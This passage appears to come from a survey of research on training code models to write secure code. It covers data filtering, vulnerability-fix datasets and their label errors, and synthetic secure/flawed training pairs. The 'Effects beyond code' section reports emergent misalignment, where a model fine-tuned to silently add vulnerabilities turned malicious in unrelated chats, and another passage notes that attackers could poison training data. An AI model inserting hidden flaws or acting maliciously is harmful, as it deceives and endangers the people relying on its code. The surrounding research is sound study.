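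These results are now dated, and they couldn't show that the training data was to blame, because OpenAI had no second Codex trained on cleaner code for comparison. Improta and colleagues made that comparison with DeepSeek-Coder, a small open-weight model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on all 4.4 million functions and another on the same set without the functions that Semgrep had flagged or couldn't parse, about 6% of the total. They then had each copy write the same 551,641 functions and checked the results with Semgrep. They also ran HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with tests.

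| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on everything | Fine-tuned on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Issues of all kinds | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security issues (approximate) | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the total number of issues by 69%, with almost no loss of working code. The percentages that Improta and colleagues report imply that security issues fell by only 45%, and that the copy fine-tuned on the cleaned data still produced about 2,760 of them, although Semgrep had found no flaws in that data. The model may have learned many of these flaws in pre-training, which covered two trillion tokens that the researchers could not clean.

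The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Semgrep both cleaned the data and checked the output, so the model could have learned to avoid the patterns Semgrep detects while making the same mistakes in other forms. In Firouzi and Ghafari's review of 1,080 programs, Semgrep missed roughly half of the flawed ones. Testing whether code from the two copies could be exploited would have been more convincing.

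The other experiments are smaller. Improta and colleagues cite one by Cotroneo and colleagues, in which models wrote more vulnerable code as the share of vulnerable training examples rose. Its training sets had fewer than 700 functions. Xia and Alalfi fine-tuned two copies of an older model, CodeT5, one on all their functions and one on only those that passed Bandit's checks. They gave each copy five tasks, but only one, checking whether a user exists in a database, produced code good enough to compare. The copy trained on unfiltered data pasted the name into the query. The other used placeholders, but its code kept repeating the same condition and would not have run. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

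Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from training data. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, identifies pre-training data as the root cause of model insecurity. He and colleagues found ten papers that link vulnerable training code to insecure output, but treat the data as one of several causes, along with the model's design, its later training and the prompt. Evidence from Copilot fits this more cautious view. In work that He and colleagues summarise, Copilot reproduced known vulnerable patterns more often than their repaired versions, but *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that it did so inconsistently across types of flaw.

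The DeepSeek-Coder experiment also supports caution, because some mistakes that were rare in the training functions became common in the output, such as leaving out the parentheses that make a function run. A model therefore does more than reproduce flaws at the rate they appear in its data. Still, removing flawed examples changed the output substantially while everything else stayed nearly the same, which is good evidence that the data is a cause.

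### The feedback loop

Developers publish much of the code that models write for them, and it ends up in the next round of training data. If that code is flawed and nobody corrects it, later models learn the mistakes of earlier ones. Ji and colleagues point out that the first code models could rely on data written almost entirely by humans, but future datasets will contain a growing share of generated code.

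Flawed generated code has reached public repositories. Fu and colleagues searched GitHub for code that developers had credited to Copilot and checked it for flaws. Of the 452 snippets they examined, 32.8% of the Python ones and 24.5% of the JavaScript ones had flaws, according to Ji and colleagues. *Enabling Secure Coding* (Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures as 29.5% and 24.2%, probably from a later version of the same study.

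A larger, newer search found a lower rate. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 GitHub files that developers had credited to AI tools, more than 90% of them to ChatGPT. CodeQL found 4,241 flaws of 77 types, but nothing in 87.9% of the files. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that generated code has improved, because the two studies covered different tools and counted different things, and CodeQL caught only about a third of the flawed programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's review. Both studies also depend on developers saying that they used AI, and those who don't say so may check their code more or less carefully.

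The loop will make training data worse only if generated code is more flawed than the code it joins, and that isn't certain. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* describes a comparison in which a language model's code had fewer vulnerabilities than answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Reviewers and analysers also catch some flaws before publication, and model developers can filter what they collect. The greatest danger seems to come from flaws that nearly every model produces. For example, almost all the working code in the CWEval study allowed forged log entries, so more generated code would make code that prevents this even rarer in public repositories.

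No study covered here has traced a flaw from one model's output into a later model's training set and then into that model's output. Ji and colleagues describe the effect of today's generated code on future models as unknown. Because anyone can publish code, an attacker could also add flawed examples on purpose, hoping that model developers will collect them.

### Would models be better off without the bad examples?

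Models can also learn how to defend a program from public material. MITRE and OWASP publish explanations of SQL injection, and many fixes for real vulnerabilities are public. Ordinary public code contains plenty of good checks too. He and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers compared generated code with human code on robustness, meaning how well a program copes with bad input and errors. The generated code was at least as robust in 94.2% of cases. The researchers' explanation was that models had learned from their training data to check inputs, but they did not test this.

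Members of an online AI safety forum have debated a proposal to leave cybersecurity information out of training data to make models less useful to attackers. One objector argued that such a model would write insecure code, much of which would go onto the internet without review by anyone who understands security, and that criminals could take over the computers running it. The objector thought the model would at best advise people to use a different tool for code that has to be secure, and expected people in a hurry to ignore that advice.

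The proposer agreed that a model with no knowledge of security might write worse code, but argued that defence and attack need largely different knowledge. A programmer has to know the common types of flaw and how to avoid them, and training data for code models should probably keep that information. But compilers and operating systems apply many protections automatically, so a programmer doesn't need to know how attackers get around them. On this view, a programmer also doesn't need the details of particular vulnerabilities from the past few years, which help attackers break into systems that nobody has updated. The proposer also questioned whether including unsafe examples might lead to more unsafe code.

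The distinction works well at the extremes, since someone writing web pages does not need advanced methods for taking control of a computer's memory. It works less well for particular vulnerabilities, because comparing a real flaw with its fix shows exactly which line made the difference, and models may need many such cases to learn the general rule. The proposer conceded that this could matter but expected the effect to be insignificant. Neither side had measured it, though the proposer suggested doing so with secure coding benchmarks.

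Developers could also keep the flawed code in the training data and label it as flawed. In 2021, OpenAI researchers suggested labeling training code by quality and then asking for high-quality code when the model is in use. The model would still learn what a pasted query looks like, but would associate it with the low-quality label. Labeling the code correctly would again be difficult.

### Effects beyond code

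Training on insecure code can affect more than the code a model writes. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model on examples in which a user asked for help finishing a program and the reply added a few lines that always contained a vulnerability. They reported that the fine-tuned model sometimes behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

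One explanation is that fine-tuning changes how the model represents the character it is playing. A character that keeps adding vulnerabilities without warning anyone may be malicious, so the model acts maliciously in other contexts too. A critic on the same forum objected that careless programmers write such code every day and vastly outnumber malicious ones. On that reasoning, the model should have become a bad engineer, and supporters of the theory would have said that result supported it too.

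A defender replied that the right comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. Broadly malicious behaviour remained rare but was more common than before, and the training also made the model more like a bad engineer. The defender also thought the examples were worse than ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them gave every user of a computer full access to a file, although nobody had asked for that.

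The critic and the defender could both be partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that one programmer in a thousand is malicious, and that malicious programmers write a certain flaw half the time while others write it 5% of the time. Then about 1% of the programmers who write the flaw are malicious. That is still a small minority, as the critic says, but it is ten times their share of all programmers, as the defender's argument requires. The critic's complaint about hindsight is harder to answer, because a theory that predicts an increase without specifying its size is difficult to refute.

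The finding does not imply that ordinary public code makes models malicious. Every answer in that fine-tuning set was vulnerable, whereas the analysers flagged only a few per cent of public functions. The risk matters more for small fine-tuning sets, where flawed examples can make up a much larger share of the data.

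## Can secure examples be collected from real vulnerability fixes?

When a developer fixes a vulnerability in a public project, the change enters the project's history as a commit, a set of edits with a short message describing them. Anyone can then recover the code from before and after the fix. For `find_user`, the two versions would differ only in the lines that build and send the query.

A vulnerability fix is a better lesson than most clean code because it comes from a place where the flaw was possible and a developer made it. It also shows that the missing check was an oversight, because somebody later added it. By contrast, a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit has no SQL injection only because it never touches a database. A model could study many such functions without learning to use a placeholder in a query.

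Security fixes mostly add defences and presumably seldom remove unneeded ones, so a model can learn from them where a check is needed but not where it would be unnecessary.

Researchers first tried to train code generators on vulnerability fixes in 2023 and 2024. The models they used are now several generations old, so how often those models wrote secure code is a poor guide to what current models would do. The data matters more today than those results because researchers still train on it and still run into the same problems when they collect more.

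### 803 pairs, checked by hand

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) started from three existing collections of fixes. Two, CrossVul and Big-Vul, come from CVE records. The third, VUDENC, comes from searching GitHub for commit messages with words that suggest a vulnerability fix.

A manual review of the commits showed that many were useless for training. VUDENC listed one commit as a fix for a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor reach files outside the permitted folder, because its message contained words such as "path" and "fix". The commit only changed a directory name. Another commit did fix a vulnerability but also reorganised unrelated code. A third used a macro that exists only in the network tool tcpdump, so a model could not apply the same fix to other programs.

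After this sorting, they had 803 pairs of functions in Python, C and C++, covering nine types of flaw. About a quarter of the pairs involve SQL injection, and all of those are in Python.

With so little data, the training method mattered a great deal. When He and Vechev fine-tuned a whole model on the pairs, with a comment marking each example as secure or vulnerable, the model stopped writing working code. Their method, SVEN, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns a prefix, a short sequence of numbers that the model processes as if it were earlier text. Training can set these numbers freely, whereas a prompt has to consist of words. SVEN's prefixes were about 0.1% of the model's size. Without further training, adding a comment that the code below was secure had no effect on the same model.

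In the lines that the fix changed, SVEN trains the model to favour the secure version over the flawed one. Everywhere else, it penalises the model for departing from its original predictions, so that the model keeps its general coding ability.

The main test used CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and 18 short tasks on the nine flaws. CodeQL passed 59.1% of the original model's outputs and 92.3% of the outputs with the prefix, not counting programs that failed to compile. In one task, a user asks for an item from a list of three. The original model's code often checked that the position was below three but not whether it was negative. With the prefix, the code almost always checked both.

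The model solved 11.7% of HumanEval problems on its first attempt, down from 14.0%. This is a relative drop of about a sixth, though He and Vechev consider such losses minor.

They also tested whether the sorting helped by training another prefix, with the same settings, on all 15,207 pairs of programs from the same collections, good and bad. It was worse at producing both secure code and working code, despite having 19 times as much data. This is unusually direct evidence that the harm from bad examples can outweigh the benefit of having more examples, because the two training runs differed only in the data.

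### From 145 million commits to 465 examples

Reading every commit by hand takes far too long for a large dataset. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, had CodeQL do most of the checking instead. Their method is called SafeCoder, and its data collection worked like a series of sieves:

| Step | What was left |
|---|---|
| Commits from public GitHub projects | 145 million |
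| The message contains suitable keywords, and the change is small | 150,000 |
| CodeQL manages to analyse the project | 25,000 |
| CodeQL finds the flaw before the commit and not after it | 1,211 |
| Rebalancing and cleaning | 465 |

The keywords differed for each type of flaw. A small change meant at most 40 lines in two files, because larger commits usually add features or reorganise code as well. These rules are crude but quick to apply, and they cut the number of commits a thousandfold before the slow analysis began.

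CodeQL then examined the whole project before and after each commit. It failed on about five in six commits, typically because they depended on libraries that it couldn't find. A commit counted as a fix if CodeQL reported a certain type of flaw before it and none of that type afterwards. About one commit in twenty met this test, and the pipeline extracted every function that those commits had changed.

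Two types of flaw dominated the filtered examples, so He, Vero and colleagues discarded some of those, along with a few that CodeQL had probably misjudged. They also added ten examples of null pointer errors because the ones from GitHub were too similar. The other 455 of the 465 examples came from the filtered GitHub data.

Each example still needed a request for the model to answer, so GPT-4 read both versions of the function and wrote a short description that would fit either. In one commit, a developer had raised the length of an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits, but the request asks only for a Python function that generates an RSA key. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to mention security because the model is supposed to learn to choose the longer key without being asked.

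### Training on the changed part

SafeCoder raises the probability of the secure version and lowers that of the flawed one, but counts only the tokens that differ between them. On average, these make up about 9% of a program. For each pair, training minimises

−Σ log *p*(changed token in the secure version) − Σ log(1 − *p*(changed token in the flawed version))

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token after reading the request and the code before it.

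In the RSA key example, suppose each number is a single token, and the model gives 2048 a probability of 30% and 1024 a probability of 60%. With natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.3 − log(1 − 0.6), or about 2.1. If training moves the probabilities to 90% and 5%, the loss falls to about 0.16. The import line and the function's name contribute nothing to the loss because they appear in both versions.

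Some fixes only insert a missing check, so the flawed version contains no token that the secure version lacks. The second sum is then empty, and training makes the check more likely but has no flawed tokens to make less likely. SVEN partly avoids this problem by marking the whole changed line in the flawed version, which helps if the fix edits a line but not if it adds a new one.

To preserve the model's other abilities, He, Vero and colleagues mixed the security examples with a much larger set of ordinary requests and answers. They also added SVEN's 803 pairs to their own 465, so SafeCoder's results come from 1,268 security examples.

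They trained six open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 60 tasks. When the models had only ordinary fine-tuning, CodeQL passed 59–70% of the outputs that could be parsed or compiled. When the training data also included the security examples, it passed 89–93%. The share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt fell in all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. These drops are small, but the paper's description of the result as "security-for-free" is not quite accurate.

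The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Secure rate, share of valid outputs | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Without lowering the flawed version | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Counting all tokens, not only the changed ones | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| SVEN's pairs only | 74.1% | 69.2% |

Contrasting the vulnerable and fixed versions helped, as did focusing on the changed tokens, so a fix appears to be more useful for training than the secure version alone. Removing the 465 new examples hurt results the most, but that comparison favours them because the researchers had written test tasks for every combination of flaw and language in the new data.

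They also tried prompting four other models to write secure code, but in these tests it worked much less well than training. A general instruction raised the secure rate by 2 to 5 points, and naming the exact flaw to avoid raised it by 3 to 8.

The gains may be inflated because CodeQL both selected the new training examples and checked the answers, and most of the new test tasks came from its own documentation of flaws. The gains in the DeepSeek-Coder experiment may be inflated for the same reason, since it relied on Semgrep in the same way. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) also points out that earlier work on secure code generation measured security on one set of tasks and working code on another. Such results can't show how often code is both secure and working. Later audits of SVEN and SafeCoder measured the two together.

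### Thousands of fixes and a small gain

Another approach is to skip most of the sorting and use all the available fixes. *Fine Tuning Large Language Model for Secure Code Generation* (Li, Sangalay and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, on real fixes. The share of its outputs without a vulnerability rose by about 10% in C, to 70.4%, and only slightly in C++, to 64.5%.

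A larger follow-up merged three collections into 4,900 vulnerability-fixing commits from 580 projects, with 14,622 C and C++ files. The researchers trained two newer models, CodeGen2 and CodeLlama, and used CodeQL to check the code the models wrote for 26 tasks in each language, with 30 attempts per task. The best gain in C was 6.4 percentage points, from 56.0% to 62.4% of compiling programs passing the check. For C++, the abstract reports a best gain of 5.0 points, but the underlying counts give 5.4, from 59.7% to 65.1%.

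The C++ result looks different if failed programs count too. Out of 780 attempts by CodeLlama:

| | Compiled | Compiled and passed CodeQL | Pass rate among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 643 | 384 | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuned on functions, with LoRA | 527 | 343 | 65.1% |
| Fine-tuned on blocks, with IA3 | 655 | 421 | 64.3% |

LoRA and IA3 fine-tune a model with little compute by training a small number of added parameters. The version with the highest pass rate wrote fewer secure programs than the original model because so many of its programs no longer compiled. The most common fault was an undefined name. The version trained on blocks with IA3 had a slightly lower pass rate but was better in practice.

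The experiment was most useful as a test of how much code to show around a fix. From the same 4,900 commits, the researchers made separate training sets of whole files, functions, blocks (such as the body of a loop) and single changed lines. Training on whole files never improved the pass rate by more than 2.8 points. Functions and blocks generally did better, which fits SafeCoder's finding that training should concentrate on the change. Models trained on single lines often did worse than the original model, perhaps because a line such as `if (index >= 0)` is hard to learn from without the code it protects.

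Adding more fixes of one type did not reliably help either. The researchers trained on increasingly large subsets of 507 commits that repaired memory errors. With LoRA, CodeGen2's pass rate in C rose from 62.5% with 100 commits to 79.2% with all 507, but in C++ it fell from 81.2% to 62.5%. Each rate is based on at most 90 programs from three tasks, so much of the change may be noise.

These gains are far smaller than the roughly 30 points that SVEN and SafeCoder achieved. The studies used different models, tasks and training methods, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. But the large set had not been sorted the way He and Vechev sorted theirs, and two of the collections it merged, Big-Vul and CVEfixes, have serious labeling problems.

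### How often the labels are wrong

Most large collections are built on the assumption that if a commit fixes a vulnerability, every function it changed was vulnerable before and is secure afterwards. Two groups checked this assumption by reading samples. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, examined 70 functions labeled vulnerable from each of four datasets. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, examined 50 such functions from each of several more datasets. They took the four figures marked here with an asterisk from earlier work by Chen and colleagues.

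| Share of "vulnerable" labels that were correct | Croft and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 24% |
| Big-Vul | 54% | 25%* |
| D2A | 29% | – |
| CrossVul | – | 48%* |
| CVEfixes | – | 52%* |
| DiverseVul | – | 60%* |
| SVEN | – | 94% |
| PrimeVul | – | 86–92% |

The two figures for Devign are too far apart for chance to explain, even with such small samples. The groups seem to have judged labels by different criteria. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed lines were related to the reported problem, did not check whether the problem could be exploited, and counted doubtful cases as correct. Ding and colleagues required the function itself to be vulnerable. They also found that many of Devign's commits did not fix vulnerabilities at all, although people had reviewed those commits when the dataset was made. The stricter criterion is better for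 training a code generator, because the model learns from the change inside that function.

The wrong labels have several causes. Sometimes the commit isn't a security fix. In D2A, the word "memory" in a commit message could be enough to suggest one. Sometimes the commit does fix a vulnerability but also renames things or replaces a number with a named constant. Sometimes a change only supports the fix, as when a developer alters how other functions call the repaired one. Croft and colleagues found that about half of Big-Vul's errors came from linking a vulnerability to the wrong commit, particularly in the browser project Chromium, which supplies 36% of the dataset's vulnerable functions.

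Like SafeCoder, D2A ran a static analyser before and after each commit and treated a warning that disappeared as a sign of a repaired flaw. Fewer than a third of D2A's labels were right, which raises doubts about SafeCoder's examples. SafeCoder's data may well be better, because it came only from small commits and every warning of the relevant type had to disappear. Over 97% of D2A's warnings, by contrast, were in the class that its analyser rated least reliable. But the accuracy of SafeCoder's examples is unknown, because neither group checked a sample of them.

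The "secure" half of a pair can be wrong too. *R+R* (2025), a study of datasets for automatic repair, found incomplete patches among the supposedly repaired versions, as well as correct code labeled as faulty. Croft and colleagues found functions that Big-Vul first listed as safe and later, after someone discovered the flaw, as vulnerable. So a fix shows, at best, that the new version lacks one particular flaw.

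Most of this research is about vulnerability detectors, which learn to raise false alarms when trained on wrong labels. Wrong labels would affect a code generator differently. If a dataset presents a commit that renames a variable as a security fix, training with SafeCoder's formula would teach the model to prefer the new name. That is mostly harmless, but it wastes one of very few examples, and many such errors might explain why SVEN's unsorted data did so badly.

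Researchers have found ways to label functions accurately without reading every commit. For the PrimeVul dataset, Ding and colleagues kept a function if it was the only one the commit had changed, or if the expert description in the CVE record pointed to it. The resulting labels were correct 86% and 92% of the time, respectively, close to the 94% for SVEN's hand-checked labels. Newer datasets use language models for the same purpose, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025). In CleanVul, a model rates from 0 to 4 how likely each change is to be a real fix, to filter out test edits and general tidying. ReposVul combines a language model with static analysers.

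### Which flaws the fixes cover

SVEN covers nine types of flaw and SafeCoder's new data covers 23, out of the 956 weaknesses in MITRE's list. Many of those 956 are rare or can't occur in ordinary application code, so the gap is less serious than it sounds. But some of the types that are covered have very few examples. Six of SafeCoder's 23 have five or fewer, including one with a single example. During training, He, Vero and colleagues repeated the examples of rare types until each combination of flaw and language had at least 20 or 40. This improved the average result and made it more stable, but it didn't make the examples more varied.

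Both sets omit important vulnerabilities such as log injection, which almost every current model gets wrong, and missing authorisation. An analyser would struggle to find fixes for missing authorisation because that requires knowing who is supposed to see which data.

This would matter less if models generalised from one flaw to another, but the evidence that they do is mixed. When He and Vechev tested SVEN on four further types of flaw, the secure rate rose from 53% to 77%, but on another 13 types it rose only from 49% to 57%. SafeCoder did worse on types outside its training data, including log injection. Of the four models tested, one improved by ten points, two barely changed and one fell by four. The SafeCoder paper concludes that the method doesn't generalise strongly, so a developer who relied on fixes would probably need examples of each flaw that mattered.

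Some datasets are larger than SVEN. The paired part of PrimeVul has 5,480 functions with their fixes, covering 88 types of flaw, according to *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026), which uses them to test detectors. That is almost seven times as many pairs as SVEN. *SecCodePRM* (2026) lists dozens of flaw types, including log injection, in another collection, PreciseBugs. But *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (July 2026) still trains on SVEN's 803 pairs, which suggests that clean examples in a form suitable for code generation are still scarce.

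Existing datasets also cover a limited range of programming languages. PrimeVul consists of C and C++ functions, and the 2025 literature review found that the commonly used datasets are strongly biased toward these languages. Coding agents do their largest share of the work for developers who use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, where the typical flaws are different. Examples of freeing memory in C are of little help in writing a TypeScript web handler. SafeCoder is an exception, with 113 examples in JavaScript and 45 in Go.

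### Examples that people write or select

Experts could also write the examples themselves, which would let them choose the flaws and the languages. *SecureCode v2.0* (Thornton, 2025) presents 1,215 examples that have passed expert review, each with a vulnerable version, a secure version and a link to a documented security incident. A later post on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, puts the total at 2,372 and describes an audit that corrected the claims about incidents to make them "accurate instead of aspirational". The original claim that every example came from a documented incident was evidently too strong.

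In a SecureCode example, a developer makes a realistic request, and the answer gives a vulnerable program, an explanation of the danger, a secure alternative, and advice on testing and monitoring. The explanation could help a model learn why a defence is necessary, which developers seldom explain fully in a commit. But the secure alternatives have several layers of defence, so they may differ from the vulnerable versions in many places. That would make it harder for a model to learn which differences matter, and the model might also learn to add every layer to every program.

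People have fine-tuned models on SecureCode. According to the description of one such model, hosted by FriendliAI, its first version used 2,185 examples from before the audit. This shows that the data can be used for training, but finding out whether the resulting models write more secure code requires the same kind of before-and-after test that SVEN and SafeCoder went through.

Expert documentation has been tested this way, though only after a language model had turned it into examples. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) has a model write training examples from the descriptions in the CWE list, and reports that four models fine-tuned on them wrote code that was more secure and more often correct. Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) similarly use sources of security knowledge to prompt leading models for pairs of insecure and secure programs. In both cases, experts supply the list of flaws and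 the explanations, while models write the code.

More speculatively, Torka and Albayrak (2024) suggest training code generators on solutions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Entries are scored, so developers could pick the best ones automatically. Torka and Albayrak cite a study of six forecasting competitions in which the top entries beat simple methods by 25% to 74%, and the 50th-place entries beat them by at least 10%.

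Kaggle scores measure how well a program forecasts sales or the weather, which has no obvious connection with security. Kaggle also doesn't require competitors to publish their code, although the winners usually do. A competition entry rarely faces a hostile user. The scores would be more useful if entrants attacked each other's programs.

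## Can models produce the secure examples themselves?

Real fixes are scarce for most types of flaw, and experts write examples slowly. A language model can cheaply write examples for any flaw on MITRE's list, in any common programming language. For *Secure-Instruct*, two commercial models wrote 15,600 secure programs for about $224.

These models often leave out defences when nobody mentions security, but they can often add them once somebody points out the flaw. Most of the published methods rely on this to produce secure examples. After training on such examples, models write code in which analysers find far fewer flaws. The gains are smaller and less consistent in tests that also require the code to work.

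### How an exercise becomes a training pair

*PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual method with cross-site scripting. The method starts with a description of the flaw and an ordinary programming exercise, here a Java program that finds the first character in a text that occurs only once. This program can't have the flaw because it prints its answer on the command line instead of building a web page.

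A language model lists situations where cross-site scripting tends to occur in Java, then rewrites the exercise to fit one of them. The new task asks for a web application that takes text from a user and displays it along with its first unrepeated character. The model is not allowed to name the flaw or ask for unsafe code, so the task reads like a normal request. But the program now has a trust boundary, because it puts untrusted text in a page.

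The model in training then attempts the task. Suppose it writes the text straight into the page, including any script an attacker has put in it. A static analyser flags the line. A model then receives the program and the analyser's warning, and repairs the program by passing the text through a function that makes it harmless. The function might replace each `<` with a code that browsers display as `<` but don't read as the start of a command. If the analyser finds nothing in the new version, the flawed and repaired programs become a training pair.

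The rewriting step matters because ordinary exercises rarely leave room for a security flaw. Only about 0.7% of the tasks in a standard coding set led the model to write code that the analyser flagged. The rewritten tasks led to about 25 times as many flawed programs.

### Where the flawed code comes from

Other researchers obtained their flawed programs differently. Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024), in *HexaCoder*, had GPT-4 repair 2,042 flawed programs that older models had written for an earlier study. Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, had GPT-4o write the task, a flawed program, a secure program and an explanation of each. Simple requests kept producing easy cases of the most common flaws, so they built each prompt from one of 534 documented security issues and one of 75 Python libraries that programmers often misuse. The resulting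 dataset, DiSCo, covers 431 types of flaw, compared with 23 in SafeCoder's new data.

In ProSec, another model writes the tasks, but the model being trained writes both the flawed programs and the repairs paired with them. The pairs therefore address mistakes that this model makes. The repairs also resemble its usual code, which should reduce the side effects of training, but developers have to generate new pairs for each model.

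In *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) produced secure examples with hand-written repair rules instead of a model. They took C programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems, and found 37,540 in which CodeQL reported one of seven types of flaw. One repair rule finds each place where a program requests memory and inserts a check that the request succeeded. The rules removed 95% of the reported flaws and left 33,975 programs with none. Such rules are predictable and take little compute, but somebody has to write them for every type of flaw. The seven types here, such as memory leaks and files left open, also have mechanical fixes, whereas a simple search and replace can't add a missing authorisation check.

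Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) take a hybrid approach in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. They start from real vulnerabilities, have a model write repairs and review its own work, and then generate tasks that don't mention security.

Secure-Instruct tested whether the flawed program is needed. In one version, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,560 flawed programs from MITRE's descriptions. CodeQL and a second analyser, SonarQube, confirmed the flaw in only 475 of them. The models then attempted five repairs of each, and 856 pairs of flawed and repaired programs passed the checks. In the other version, the models wrote the set of 15,600 secure programs directly.

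The larger set gave better results, but when the researchers cut it to about the size of the smaller one, the two were nearly equal. For CodeLlama-7B, 64.4% of all outputs passed CodeQL after training on the pairs and 61.9% after training on secure programs alone. For StarCoder-1B, the rates were 63.4% with the pairs and 66.2% with secure programs alone. This seems to conflict with SafeCoder's results, where removing the contrast with flawed code lowered the secure rate by 5 to 12 points. But Secure-Instruct's two sets also differed in other ways. The pairs covered 25 types of flaw and the secure programs 44, and only the pairs came with SafeCoder's training method and ordinary coding examples. The flawed versions may well have helped, and the secure programs' wider coverage may have made up for not having them.

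### How much help the repairing model needs

Hajipour and colleagues tested what GPT-4 needed to repair flawed code, using three prompts on 30 programs for each of five types of flaw. The first prompt only asked the model to find and fix any vulnerabilities. The second included CodeQL's report, which gives the type of flaw and the line number. The third added a hint about the usual defence, adapted mostly from MITRE's advice. For cross-site scripting, the hint was that the most effective remedy is to encode, escape or quote the output properly.

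| Share of programs repaired, according to CodeQL | Cross-site scripting | Average of five types |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 47% | 43% |
| CodeQL's report | 63% | 63% |
| CodeQL's report and a hint | 87% | 84% |

Even with the faulty line pointed out, GPT-4 left more than a third of the programs unrepaired. Adding general advice about the defence fixed more than half of those failures. With the full prompt, GPT-4 repaired 1,776 of the 2,042 programs. It is now an old model, and current ones would presumably need less help.

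### What training does with the pairs

Hajipour and colleagues trained only on the tokens that the repair had added or replaced. This makes those tokens more likely, but it leaves out the second half of SafeCoder's formula, which makes the flawed tokens less likely.

The researchers also changed how the model writes code afterwards. A defence may depend on a library that the program has to import in its first lines. To repair one page, for example, GPT-4 had to import a function called `escape`. If a developer has already written the import lines and asks the model to continue, the model can't go back and add another. The researchers therefore let the model add imports before it writes the rest of the code.

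The extra step accounts for nearly half of the improvement in one model, CodeGen-350M. CodeQL flagged 281 of its Python outputs before training, 174 after training, and 81 with both training and the extra step. The step didn't help the untrained model, whose flagged outputs rose from 281 to 291, so the model first had to learn which imports were useful.

Xu and colleagues trained on preference pairs and added a second kind of pair to prevent overuse of the new defences. A model trained only to prefer sanitised text may start sanitising everywhere, which in a command-line program would garble the output without making anything safer. So for the original exercise, they marked the plain program as better and the sanitised web version as worse. Few other datasets include examples of where a defence doesn't belong, and such examples are also the main thing missing from real fixes.

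When Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of these ordinary pairs in the training data for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the analyser flagged 6% of the model's outputs, down from 41% before training. But the model's score on ordinary coding problems fell from 43% to 15%. When they kept 70% of the pairs, the analyser flagged 26% of outputs and the coding score was 45%.

Saqib and colleagues trained in two stages. In the first, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to explain the possible flaw and its fix and then write the secure program. The second stage, localised preference optimisation, used both programs and minimised

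−log σ( β [ *C*(secure) − *C*(flawed) ] − γ ) − α *R*(secure)

*C* is the sum of log *p* over the tokens that differ between the two programs, divided by the program's length. *R* is the sum of log *p* over the remaining tokens of the secure program. The first part widens the gap between the secure and flawed versions of the changed lines until it exceeds a margin set by γ. The second part, weighted by α, is ordinary fine-tuning on the rest of the secure program.

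The second part is necessary because a model can satisfy the first while writing nonsense around the changed lines, and analysers find few flaws in nonsense. The researchers removed one ingredient at a time from the training of StarCoder2-7B:

| | Valid outputs flagged by an analyser | Ordinary problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| First stage only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
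| Both stages | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Without concentrating on changed tokens | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Without fine-tuning on the other tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Without written reasoning | 12.2% | 18.8% |

Without the focus on changed tokens, the second stage did not improve on the first. More surprisingly, leaving out the reasoning (last row) hardly affected security but halved the number of ordinary problems solved. Saqib and colleagues suggest that the reasoning keeps training from improving security at the expense of everything else.

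### Fewer flagged programs

The table gives one of the better results from each project. The rows are not comparable with one another because the tests differ.

| | Training data | Models trained | Security | Ordinary coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hajipour and colleagues | 1,776 pairs in Python, C and C++ | 4, up to 16 billion parameters | CodeGen-2B: flagged outputs fell from 456 to 65 | 22.4% to 21.7%, within ten attempts |
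| Xu and colleagues | About 10,000 preference pairs in five languages | 5, up to 7 billion | CodeLlama-7B: flagged share fell from 52% to 26% | 24.9% to 29.0% |
| Saqib and colleagues | 9,987 pairs in Python | 4, up to 7 billion | StarCoder2-7B: flagged share of valid outputs fell from 56% to 11% | 33.2% to 38.9% |
| *Secure-Instruct* | 15,600 secure programs in six languages | 4, up to 7 billion | CodeLlama-7B: flagged share fell from 52% to 30% | 25.5% to 35.6% |
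| Chae and colleagues | 33,975 repaired programs in C | 4, up to 16 billion | StarCoder2-7B: outputs that compiled and passed rose from 19 to 43 of 68 | Not tested |

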